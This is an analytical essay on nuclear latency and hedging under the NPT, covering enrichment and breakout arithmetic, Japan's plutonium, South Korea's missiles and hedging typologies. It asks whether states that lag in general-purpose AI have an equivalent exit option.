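# Nuclear latency and hedging as an exit option, and whether general-purpose AI has an equivalent

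## The argument and the background it needs

Nuclear latency is the technical capacity of a state without nuclear weapons to build them. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) calls Japan the clearest example, because it has a large civilian nuclear industry, a stock of separated plutonium and the industrial depth to turn these into a weapon fairly quickly. Japan has promised by treaty not to make nuclear weapons, but a future government that decided the promise was a mistake would already have the means to start building them.

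A country that relies on another country's AI has much less to fall back on. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a short list of organisations, which at first included no firm or government outside the United States. When Anthropic wanted to expand the list, the US government intervened. Governments that were left off could wait or use a weaker model. Anton Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* presents this as a warning to every country without a leading AI developer of its own. Leicht also cites the Trump administration's use of export-control powers in June to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for a time. That is weaker evidence, because American customers lost the model too, as Leicht conceded in an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

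One argument based on this contrast is that a state that gave up the bomb could change its mind later, but a state that stays behind in AI cannot, because the leaders will have moved on by the time it wants to catch up. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of what the nuclear and non-nuclear states agreed to, and of how AI models are made.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 binds Japan. Its eleven short articles, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, divide members into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other country joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and no later test can change a country's class. India, which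 tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons.

Under Article II, the non-nuclear states promise not to receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them. Article III adds safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to bombs. In Article I, the five nuclear powers promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them. In Article VI, they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no date for it.

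Article IV contains most of what the non-nuclear states got in return. It recognises an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and know-how. But the peaceful and military routes share much of their equipment. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for weapons, and a plant that reprocesses spent fuel separates plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk magazine that a state can honour all its obligations and still come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon.

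Article X of the treaty also lets a party withdraw. The treaty originally ran for twenty-five years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The renunciation therefore has no end date, and a state that wants to be released from it has to withdraw.

All this held up better than most people expected. President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and by Robichaud's count two dozen countries keep some latency as a hedge.

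### General-purpose AI and who builds it

AI may change far more than nuclear weapons did, which transformed war and little else. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe the bomb as deep but narrow in its effects, early information technology as broad but shallow, and advanced AI as likely to be both deep and broad. Here, AI means general-purpose AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the legal term to the EU's AI Act, which uses it for models that learn from large amounts of data and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, whatever product they end up in. The models behind today's chatbots and coding agents are the obvious cases.

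A developer makes such a model by running a learning algorithm over a very large body of data, adjusting the model's numerical parameters, or "weights", until it performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date, and training compute is a rough proxy for capability. A Californian law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and Schwab and colleagues used that threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train general-purpose models, but their estimated compute falls below it. The most capable models come mostly from the United States and China, and other states must, as Schwab and colleagues put it, govern models from companies they can neither license nor tax.

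Compute on this scale requires many specialised chips, which few companies can supply. Nvidia dominates their design, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the most advanced ones, using machines from one Dutch manufacturer, ASML. The expense also limits who can compete. In 2024 Emery-Xu and colleagues estimated that the computing power for many frontier applications cost around $100 million, while each use of a finished model could cost as little as a few cents. These economies of scale favour the companies that already have the most customers.

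The finished model is a file of numbers. Most leading American developers keep that file on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so the customer never holds the model and the seller can cut off access. If a developer publishes the file instead, the model is called open-weight. Anyone with enough chips can download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot take it back. Much of the hope for countries behind the frontier depends on such models, and Leicht thinks Chinese firms, which have released many of them, are losing interest in releasing more.

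AI capabilities are advancing fast enough that people in the field measure leads in months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues listed offensive hacking and meaningful help towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the abilities that recent models have and their predecessors lacked.

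### The argument, step by step

The claim that staying behind in AI costs more than giving up the bomb rests on four premises.

1. Non-nuclear states kept the practical capacity to reverse their choice.
2. That capacity mattered to their accepting a lower status than the nuclear powers.
3. The AI frontier moves, and its leaders' advantage compounds: being ahead helps them to advance faster.
4. No affordable hedge exists in AI, i.e. a state cannot cheaply keep a capacity in reserve that would let it catch up later.

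Conclusion: abstaining in AI is effectively permanent, and so costs a state more than forgoing the bomb.

The claim that followers stay behind permanently depends only on premises 3 and 4. If AI leads compound and hedging is out of reach, it holds whatever happened in nuclear history. The nuclear premises are included for comparison, but the comparison needs a further assumption that none of the four premises supplies. Being shut out permanently harms a state only if it needs the technology and can't count on buying access. Whether it can count on buying access depends on politics in Washington and Beijing as much as on technology.

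The word "abstaining" also doesn't quite fit AI. Non-nuclear states signed a renunciation, but most countries behind in AI have renounced nothing and simply lack the money, the chips or the concentration of talent. The nearest thing to a decision to abstain is the case Leicht worries about, in which a government tired of the disruption opts out of development, access deals and rapid adoption all at once. Leicht calls this a "near-permanent abdication" from the world stage, which is about as close as anyone comes to the conclusion above.

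### Who holds the premises, and who doubts them

Few people would deny outright that non-nuclear states kept the capacity to build weapons, but how usable it was is disputed. Robichaud recounts that after India's 1974 test, the nuclear exporters tightened their controls, the major powers pressured their allies, and states that went too far faced a real prospect of sanctions or air strikes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. A capacity that exposes a state to attack once the state starts using it is a poorer exit option than premise 1 suggests.

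It is harder to show that latency helped states accept their lower status, because they had so many other reasons to accept it. Robichaud lists security guarantees, nuclear export controls and the threat of punishment, and thinks the norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than any of these. Emery-Xu and colleagues emphasize the guarantees. They argue that a great power could protect a small state better than its own weapons would, and that a regional arms race would probably have left everyone in it less safe. On either account, latency could be little more than a by-product of nuclear energy. The limited support for premise 2 comes from treaties in general. Finke expects governments to prefer an AI agreement that leaves them a plausible way out, since their view of the risks may change quickly. But this is a prediction about AI negotiators, and Japan or Sweden in the 1960s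 may have reasoned quite differently.

The idea that an AI lead compounds has more supporters. Leicht argues that capable models help to make more capable models, revenue buys more computing power, and users generate data that attracts more users. "The self-improvement gap grows by the month," Leicht writes. Davidson (2025) describes an economic version in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work.) If the growth rate itself keeps rising after AGI, an economy that starts ahead pulls further ahead every year, until it produces more than 99% of the world's output. The extreme outcome is called decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely.

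A country could stay exactly two years behind the frontier and still find the difference in wealth growing, if growth at the frontier speeds up. The funder Coefficient Giving compares the leading and following economies to riders in the Tour de France. On the flat, a thirty-second gap is a fixed distance, but once the leader reaches a descent, the same thirty seconds becomes a longer and longer distance.

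Davidson also gives the best-known reply, that laggards may keep up by copying, which economists call technological diffusion, and finds it fairly convincing. RAND, the American research institute, describes the debate as one between this view, that early leads erode and only the speed is uncertain, and the fear that AGI differs from earlier technologies in ways that let a leader entrench itself permanently. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) raises the same possibility, of a second split between rich and poor countries like the one the Industrial Revolution opened, but calls the future impact of AI uncertain and concentrates on present data.

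Pessimists about hedging argue that no hedge is affordable. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht's educated guess is that a coalition of allied countries would need something like $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model that could really compete. Leicht thinks no treasury would happily buy a share, because the project has no clear customers and American pressure could stop it, but also says that Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea could afford the sum between them. The pessimists' claim is therefore mostly about political will here, and the estimate is for joining the leaders, which is a good deal more than a hedge requires.

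The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) is more hopeful, finding that mid-sized economies could probably pool enough computing power to produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up afterwards would take significantly more investment. Ward-Jackson and McBride propose a more modest goal, "AI latency", which is a standing capacity to build a good-enough model if access to the best ones stops. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers should instead compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. That may well be the better use of their money, but it doesn't help a country that has just lost access to frontier models.

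### The nuclear analogy in writing on AI

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on subjects from the secrecy of the Manhattan Project to the safety rules for power stations. These works report large differences between the two technologies. AI is software, so it is hard to detect and easy to copy. Private firms lead its development, whereas states led the development of the bomb. No event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about AI's dangers. Hatz still thinks the comparison is worth making, partly because finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson.

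Several of these writers want a form of NPT for AI. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would build on existing export controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that cites the NPT as precedent for its opening article, but acknowledges that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a regime they call "NPT+", in which a few powers keep the technology, agree on norms for its use and compensate everyone else. They concede that it would probably divide the world into haves and have-nots for as long as it lasted. They do not know whether the incentive to race for AI would fade, as it did with nuclear weapons once each superpower could strike back after an attack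 and one more warhead added little.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn criticize such plans in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI has no ingredient like plutonium or enriched uranium that a cartel of suppliers could withhold. Chips come closest, but smugglers have already moved advanced ones into China, and better algorithms can make up for some of the shortage. A country also either has a bomb or doesn't, whereas the value of AI rises by degrees with its quality. They are addressing people who want to control the spread of AI, but their argument is fairly good news for a country that is behind, because it can eventually get what nobody can withhold. The one exception they allow is a breakthrough to superintelligence, which might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage.

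The argument about exit options uses the nuclear case as a contrast, so pointing out that AI and nuclear weapons differ does not refute it. The argument does need the differences to leave states that lag in AI worse off than non-nuclear states were, and some plainly do. A non-nuclear state knew roughly what its neighbours' bombs could do, whereas a state that lags in AI can't foresee everything the leaders might build. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers how states might reassure one another about their AI, describes a bargain in which the leaders keep developing AI but promise never to build anything that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. The promise can cover only foreseeable technologies. By the time unforeseen ones arrive, the lagging state may be at a massive technological and economic disadvantage,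 and a government that expects this has reason to refuse the bargain at the start.

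## Nuclear latency: the capacity a state keeps without a weapon

Whether non-nuclear states kept a real exit option depends on their ability to build a weapon and how soon they could do it. Latency is this technical capacity, whatever the government wants. A state can acquire it on purpose or as a by-product of an ambitious nuclear power industry.

Some specialists, including Levite and Dalton (2026) in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, use "latency" only for capabilities that a state built up unintentionally, with no plan for a weapons option. By that definition, Japan would stop being latent if a prime minister privately came to see its plutonium as a reserve for weapons, even if nothing in its plants had changed. It is simpler to use "latency" for the capacity, whatever the motive, and "hedging" for the policy of keeping it on purpose. Motives are also easy to misjudge. Levite (2019),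 in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that intelligence agencies and scholars have repeatedly seen a desire for the bomb in governments that had little or none.

A civil reactor programme doesn't make a state latent by itself. Most power reactors run on lightly enriched uranium, and a country that buys this fuel abroad and leaves it in a storage pool after use has no material it could put in a bomb. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) found that 69 countries had operated at least a research reactor by 2012, but only 31 had developed the ability to enrich uranium or to separate plutonium from used fuel, which they treat as the core of latency.

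A secret weapons programme differs from latency because it involves a decision to pursue a weapon and an effort to hide it. A latent state can do all its work in the open, under IAEA inspection, without breaking any promise. In practice the two have often overlapped. By Fuhrmann and Tkach's count, 22 of the 31 states built at least one such plant with a military purpose, and 21 built at least one in secret. Ten of the 31 went on to make nuclear weapons, but a small majority of the rest also had a military plant. Purely civilian latency like Japan's has therefore been the less common kind.

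### Uranium, plutonium and the work already done

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and getting either is usually the hardest part. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical but slightly heavier. An enrichment plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in fast centrifuges, which push the heavier molecules outwards. The plant then draws off gas with a little more uranium-235 in it and repeats the process many times. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to 3–5%, and weapons-grade uranium usually means 90% or more.

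Enriching uranium to 5% uranium-235 takes most of the effort needed to reach 90%, because the effort goes into removing uranium-238, and most of that is removed early. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kg of power-reactor fuel, 26 kg of typical research-reactor fuel or 5.6 kg of weapons-grade material. Nearly nine-tenths of the original mass is gone by the time the uranium is power-reactor fuel, so the plant has far less to handle from then on.

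Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute published results from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin, which show that making a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 170 SWU from natural uranium, 63 SWU from uranium at 3.67%, and 18 SWU from uranium at just under 20%. The same formula gives about 51 SWU from uranium at 5%. For uranium at 60%, Goldston calculated in *Iran’s Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* that only about 1% of the work remained for Iran's actual stockpile in mid-2025.

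| Enrichment level | Where it occurs | Share of the work to 90% already done |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | Limit in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | About 63% |
| 5% | Power-reactor fuel | About 70% |
| 20% | Some research-reactor fuel | About 90% |
| 60% | Iran's most enriched stock | About 99% |

The shares shift by a few percentage points depending on how much uranium-235 the plant is assumed to leave in its waste. Henderson assumes 0.4%.

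Breakout time, the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, is roughly the remaining enrichment work divided by the plant's capacity. The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is a "significant quantity", which for highly enriched uranium means 25 kg of uranium-235. In Henderson's example, a plant that can do 6,000 SWU a year would need about a month if it started with uranium enriched to just under 20%. On the same arithmetic, it would need about three and a half months from 3.67% uranium and more than nine months from natural uranium.

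The stock must also be large enough. A few kilograms of uranium enriched to 20% save little time, because the plant must make up the rest from less enriched material. So breakout time falls as a stock grows and as its enrichment level rises. This is why the 2015 deal with Iran restricted stocks as well as centrifuges. By Henderson's account, the deal lengthened Iran's estimated breakout time from two or three months to more than a year.

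This helps a state that wants to keep the option of building a weapon. If it has its own enrichment plant and an ordinary stock of reactor fuel, it has already done most of the enrichment work needed to make weapons-grade uranium, and electricity customers have paid for it. This is also why inspectors watch civilian plants so closely.

A reactor turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, which stays in the used fuel among intensely radioactive waste. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically, behind heavy shielding. Pochon (2026), in *Time for Nuclear Recycling?*, traces the standard method, PUREX, to weapons programmes and notes that Japan is the only state without nuclear weapons that uses it. Plutonium needs no equivalent of the long enrichment of uranium from 5% to 90%. A state with separated plutonium has finished the slowest part of getting material,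 and the IAEA's significant quantity is only 8 kg.

### Why breakout time is a minimum

Levite and Dalton divide a weapons option into five parts. The first is fissile material, the only part that breakout time measures. The second is weaponisation, meaning the people, skills and facilities to build a working warhead around the material. The third is delivery, by missile or aircraft. The fourth is armed forces that can store, move, protect and fire the weapons under reliable command. The fifth is a strategy for advancing quickly if the state decides to, while holding back until then.

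Centrifuges produce enriched uranium as a gas, which must then be turned into metal components. Goldston notes that the IAEA allows one to three weeks for this. Building the warhead may take much longer, and outsiders rarely know how much of that work a state has already done. When Henderson wrote about Iran, some analysts thought it would need two years to assemble a bomb, while others thought most of the weaponisation work might be complete. This disagreement is far larger than any error in the enrichment calculations.

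The arithmetic also assumes that every machine runs perfectly and that nobody interferes. A state that tried to hide its work would probably take longer than one that expelled the inspectors and rushed. One significant quantity is enough for only one bomb, which is a weak deterrent because testing it would leave the state with none.

Analysts use breakout time anyway because fissile material is the part of a weapons programme they can count. The IAEA has no routine mandate to investigate warhead work or missiles, and Levite and Dalton doubt that even insiders can estimate progress on these parts well. Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein a pace of progress that was technically impossible. A programme's own experts know its state in detail, but most have never assembled a weapon.

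Breakout time is still useful. A state could do much of the other work in advance, so that material was the last thing it lacked. Its breakout time would then be close to the total time it needed to build a weapon. Levite and Dalton's definition of a threshold state covers more than material. Such a state could have at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one. They add that a deliverable warhead may well take longer.

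### Counting latent states

Estimates of how many countries are latent have ranged from five to nearly seventy, mostly because analysts counted different things. One older method scored countries on general indicators such as steel production, trained engineers and experience with research reactors. Fuhrmann and Tkach point out that Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela had the highest possible score in 2001 on a version of this method, although none of them could make fissile material.

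Fuhrmann and Tkach's own Nuclear Latency dataset counts enrichment and reprocessing plants directly, from 1939 to 2012. The 2015 article describes 241 plants in 31 countries, and the later release, *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann 2016), has 253. They started with the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, reasoning that a country without one was very unlikely to attempt anything harder, and searched trade journals, IAEA records and other public sources for each. They listed a plant once they had two independent sources for it, and most had five or more. They included any plant on which construction had started. They counted two technologies on one site as two plants, and did the same for a plant that a government moved elsewhere.

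They recorded each plant's size and operating dates, whether it served military purposes, whether the state built it in secret, whether inspectors had access and whether foreigners helped. About 40% of the plants were laboratory facilities, and the rest were split evenly between pilot and commercial plants. The number in operation peaked in 1987, at 99 in 22 countries, and fell sharply after the Soviet Union collapsed.

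The dataset's main weakness is that it counts a country as latent if it has one plant of any size. Algeria and Romania each qualify with a single facility, and Yugoslavia qualifies although it could produce only laboratory quantities of plutonium. Fuhrmann and Tkach acknowledge this and record plant size so that other researchers can set a stricter test. Some secret plants are probably missing, and the data stop in 2012. The dataset also covers only the ability to produce nuclear material. It leaves out missiles and warhead design, so a country with an enrichment plant is included even if it doesn't know how to make a warhead.

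Even by this generous count, the premise that non-nuclear states kept a practical way back applies only to a fairly small group of industrial countries and a few poorer ones that had weapons ambitions. If ten of the 31 countries built weapons, only about twenty others have ever had the plants, while more than 180 countries belong to the NPT as non-nuclear states. Most of these states renounced a weapon they had no means of building, and kept little that would help them reverse the decision.

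Fuhrmann and Tkach also used the data to test whether latency protects a state. From 1945 to 2000, a country with an enrichment or reprocessing plant, but no bomb, was nearly 40% less likely to be the target of a militarised dispute, with other measured factors held constant. They call the evidence preliminary and do not claim that latency caused the difference. Because they treated a small laboratory much like Japan's whole industry, their test can't show how much capacity a state would need for any protection.

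### Japan's plutonium and rockets

Japan had about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). Of this, 9.9 tonnes was in Japan, while 21.7 tonnes in Britain and 12.8 tonnes in France were left over from contracts to reprocess Japanese fuel. The total hardly changed during the year, but 1.3 tonnes was shipped from France to Japan as fuel for the Takahama power station. Japan separated no new plutonium in 2025 and loaded none into a reactor. In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use.

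Only Japan's domestic stock matters for a sudden change of policy, since Britain and France would be very unlikely to ship plutonium to a country that was leaving the NPT. That stock is 9.9 tonnes, more than 1,200 times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg. The comparison somewhat overstates Japan's capacity, because most of the stock is already mixed with uranium, as powder or finished fuel, and a weapons programme would have to separate it again. The plutonium also came largely from power reactors, which makes it less suitable for weapons than plutonium made for the purpose, though the IAEA applies the same 8 kg figure to both.

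Outsiders now know less about where Japan's separated plutonium is. Matsukubo explains in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory* that the official figures used to give details for each facility and process, but since 2022 they have combined the holdings of the two organisations that run the main plants.

Japan's ability to separate more plutonium depends on a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, which has been under construction since 1993 and is meant to handle 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. In March 2026 the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected construction to finish in the fiscal year ending March 2027 and no plutonium to be recovered that year. Because of the many delays, Pochon doubts that the plant will ever operate. Rokkasho also has an enrichment plant, which is small by commercial standards. The World Nuclear Association reports that the plant's operator has installed about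 75,000 SWU a year of newer centrifuges since 2012, against a plan for 1.5 million. The installed capacity is still more than ten times that of the plant in Henderson's example.

Japan also has rockets that could in principle become long-range missiles. Its M-V, a solid-fuel space launcher that flew from 1997 to 2006, could put nearly two tonnes into low orbit, and a smaller solid-fuel rocket, Epsilon, followed in 2013. Solid fuel suits weapons because crews can store a rocket with its fuel inside and launch it at short notice, whereas many liquid-fuelled rockets need filling first. But a space launcher flies from a fixed pad after long preparation, and its payload doesn't have to come back down on a target. Japan has a little experience with re-entry, since its Hayabusa probe returned a capsule from an asteroid to the Australian desert in 2010. Epsilon's recent record is a reason for caution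 about a quick conversion. One launch failed in 2022, and the second-stage motor for an improved version exploded in ground tests in 2023 and 2024.

Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a nuclear weapon vary widely. Joe Biden, then the US vice-president, said in 2016 that Japan could do it "virtually overnight". Levite and Dalton think it could probably develop nuclear weapons within months. An internal Japanese government study, which the newspaper Sankei Shimbun reported in 2006, estimated that a prototype of a small warhead would take three to five years or more.

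These estimates differ partly because they refer to different things. Japan might build a first crude device in months if it used its domestic plutonium and had the whole government behind the effort. Building a warhead small enough to fit a missile is much harder, and building an arsenal that could survive an attack is harder still. Japan has no publicly known weaponisation programme, no test site and no military organisation for handling nuclear weapons. Months therefore seems plausible for the first device but too short for anything Japan could rely on against China or North Korea, which already have missiles pointed at it. This capacity does not show that Japan intends to build a weapon, and Levite and Dalton find little public evidence that Tokyo has active plans for one.

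### South Korea's missiles

South Korea is strong in missiles, where Japan is weak. It has built an advanced force of conventionally armed missiles. Its government has long wanted a plant to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, but it has none in operation. A 1979 understanding with the United States limited its ballistic missiles to a range of 180 km. Washington relaxed the limits in stages and agreed to end them in 2021. That September, South Korea became the first country without nuclear weapons to launch a ballistic missile from a submarine. In 2024 it paraded the Hyunmoo-5, which reportedly carries a warhead of about eight tonnes and is meant to destroy deeply buried bunkers.

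The military case for South Korea's missiles is conventional, since they could strike North Korean leaders and missiles sheltered underground. No treaty bars South Korea from having them, and the NPT has no rule about delivery vehicles. Yet a country that can launch heavy payloads accurately from land and from submarines has solved much of the delivery problem for any warhead it might build later. It also has crews, bases and command systems, which Levite and Dalton count as a separate requirement.

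South Korea would still have to obtain fissile material, and on present evidence that would take far longer than it would for Japan. Levite and Dalton observe that a state ahead on warheads and missiles but behind on material can have a usable weapon soon after the material arrives. A breakout estimate for such a state would therefore be closer to the full time needed to get a usable weapon than an estimate for Japan would be.

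### How long an unused capacity lasts

An exit option is useful only if it lasts until a state needs it, possibly decades later. Plutonium lasts well. The stock Japan keeps in Britain fell from 21,713 kg to 21,693 kg during 2025, a loss of about 0.1%, which is what radioactive decay would produce. Highly enriched uranium lasts even longer.

Plants are less durable. Argentina restarted an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 2010, more than two decades after production there had stopped, which suggests that a mothballed site can be useful to a later government. But production stopped again in 2018, and the World Nuclear Association reports that the plant has served neither commercial customers nor exports. Japan has had to replace its older centrifuges and is years behind its own plan for doing so. Levite and Dalton list facilities, knowledge and staff among the assets that decay without deliberate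 and costly maintenance.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, makes the best-known argument about knowledge. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and can't fully write down, such as a machinist's feel for a difficult metal or a designer's sense of which calculation to distrust. MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on interviews with weapons designers and on the history of early programmes. They noted that later nuclear states often took about as long as the Manhattan Project, even though these states knew that a bomb was possible and some had detailed information from spies. If documents were enough, copying should have been much faster. They concluded that if all design work stopped and nobody trained successors, nuclear weapons would be, in an important but qualified sense, uninvented,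 and a state that wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the craft.

An American episode supports them. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a material code-named Fogbank, which it had last produced in the 1980s, to refurbish submarine warheads. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Recovering the process took years and cost tens of millions of dollars, even though the United States had more experience with nuclear weapons than any other country and the gap was only about a decade.

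One good reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi rests on an experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1960s, decades before modern computers. A few young physicists with no weapons background worked from unclassified sources and produced a design that experts judged credible. This is evidence against the idea that only veterans have the knowledge to design a weapon. It is much weaker evidence about manufacturing, because the physicists built nothing, and much of the knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind is workshop knowledge.

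A second reply to their comparison of programmes is that early nuclear states spent much of their time and money producing fissile material, so the length of a programme is weak evidence of how hard the warhead was to build. A latent state with tonnes of plutonium already has that material. Losing tacit knowledge would therefore set it back less than the history suggests, though nobody has measured how much less.

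Civilian work can also keep some of the relevant skills alive. Japan trains nuclear chemists and precision engineers for its own industries, and modern machine tools have moved some of a machinist's skill into software. But civilian work doesn't give a country practice in combining all the parts, which Levite and Dalton consider especially difficult. The loss of weapons knowledge matters less for Japan, since it has never had a team that built a weapon. Sweden did serious weapons research in the 1950s and 1960s and then stopped, and most of the people who held that knowledge are now dead.

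The replies weaken the claim but do not overturn it. They make it unlikely that an industrial state with its own plutonium would have to start again from nothing. But as experienced people retire, returning to weapons would take the state more time and money, even though its plutonium stock hardly changes.

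## Nuclear hedging: keeping that capacity on purpose

Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002) defines nuclear hedging as a national strategy between pursuing nuclear weapons and giving them up. A hedging state maintains, or at least appears to maintain, a realistic option to build weapons with its own technology within several weeks to a few years. A state can therefore hedge partly by bluffing.

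Levite wanted to explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states feared in the 1960s never appeared. Part of his answer is that many governments had only ever been hedging, so they could stop without reversing a decision. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, agrees that governments rarely give up once they have fully committed to a bomb, and that most apparent reversals were by hedgers. But Levite gives the United States most of the credit for states' restraint, because it created a political climate that rewarded holding back. If he is right, American offers and threats did more than hedging to reconcile states to a lower status.

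### Three kinds of hedge

The political scientist Vipin Narang divides hedgers into three kinds in *Seeking the Bomb* (2022). Shaw (2022) sets out the scheme in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, starting with whether a state faces an acute security threat. A state that doesn't is a technical hedger, which develops useful technology and leaves the weapons question open. A threatened state that a great power has formally promised to defend is an insurance hedger, which prepares to build weapons in case the promise fails. A threatened state without such a promise is a hard hedger if its leaders cannot agree on building the bomb. If they can agree, it stops hedging and starts building.

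| Kind of hedge | Circumstances | A state that fits | A state that is hard to classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | No acute threat | Bangladesh | Brazil |
| Insurance | Acute threat, with a great-power guarantee | Japan | Turkey |
| Hard | Acute threat, no guarantee, no agreement at home | Sweden | Iran |

Narang named Bangladesh and Egypt as technical hedgers in a 2018 interview with Michael Shellenberger, *How Nations Go Nuclear*. Bangladesh buys its reactors and fuel from Russia and can neither enrich nor reprocess, so it lacks the capacity Levite's definition requires. If Bangladesh counts as a hedger, so does almost any country with a nuclear power station. Brazil also fits the category awkwardly, because its navy ran an enrichment programme although no neighbour threatened the country's survival. According to a secret Brazilian document from 1978 that Fuhrmann quotes, latency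 raised Brazil's bargaining power.

Turkey belongs to NATO and, by Narang's count, hosted about 50 American nuclear bombs in 2018. Those facts suggest an insurance hedger, but Narang suspected that Turkey was preparing for a break with its protector, and he could not say clearly what threat it faced. Iran had many enemies and no security guarantee. It ran a secret nuclear weapons programme until about 2003, and specialists still dispute what its leaders wanted after that. Outsiders can have trouble telling a hard hedger from a state that is building a bomb slowly and cautiously.

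Narang also called Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates insurance hedgers, although neither had a defence treaty with the United States, and the Emirates had promised Washington not to enrich or reprocess. Switzer (2024), in *Seeking The Bomb*, argues that a signed treaty matters less than whether a state believes its protector will act. That belief would be a better test, but a list of alliances doesn't show it. Switzer concludes that the scheme is a useful rule of thumb rather than a statistically testable model.

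### Telling a hedge from a fuel industry

Shellenberger's summary of Narang's scheme gives some visible signs of each type of hedger. A technical hedger has civilian reactors but does no warhead work, and only people on the political fringe discuss a bomb. An insurance hedger could make weapons-grade material, has done a little warhead work and occasionally debates the bomb. A hard hedger does more of this work, and mainstream politicians discuss weapons openly.

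Warhead research, such as shaping explosives around a metal core or preparing a test site, is the most informative sign because a fuel company has no use for it. But it is easy to hide in an ordinary laboratory. The plants are visible, but their purpose is ambiguous. An observer can ask whether a plant's size suits the country's reactors, whether the armed forces run it, whether the government declared it promptly and whether it enriches beyond what any reactor needs. Still, an unprofitable plant may be a hedge or just a bad investment.

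Some statistical evidence points towards security motives. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, found that only five states with purely civilian programmes (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) had ever been able to enrich or reprocess. They also found that alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity predicted which states became latent, while domestic energy needs generally did not. This is good evidence about latent states as a group, but it does not settle the motive of any one state.

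A minister who wants energy independence and a minister who wants a weapons option may also vote for the same reprocessing plant without ever having to discuss their reasons. Internal government papers are therefore usually better evidence of a hedge than the plants are, and several governments' papers from the 1960s are now public.

### Sweden's freedom of action

In August 1945 Sweden's supreme commander asked the country's new defence research institute what it could find out about the atomic bomb. By 1954 the next commander, Nils Swedlund, was publicly asking for nuclear weapons. Sweden was neutral and had no ally bound to defend it. Its officers reasoned that a Soviet invasion force would have to gather ships and troops in a few places, where small nuclear weapons could destroy them.

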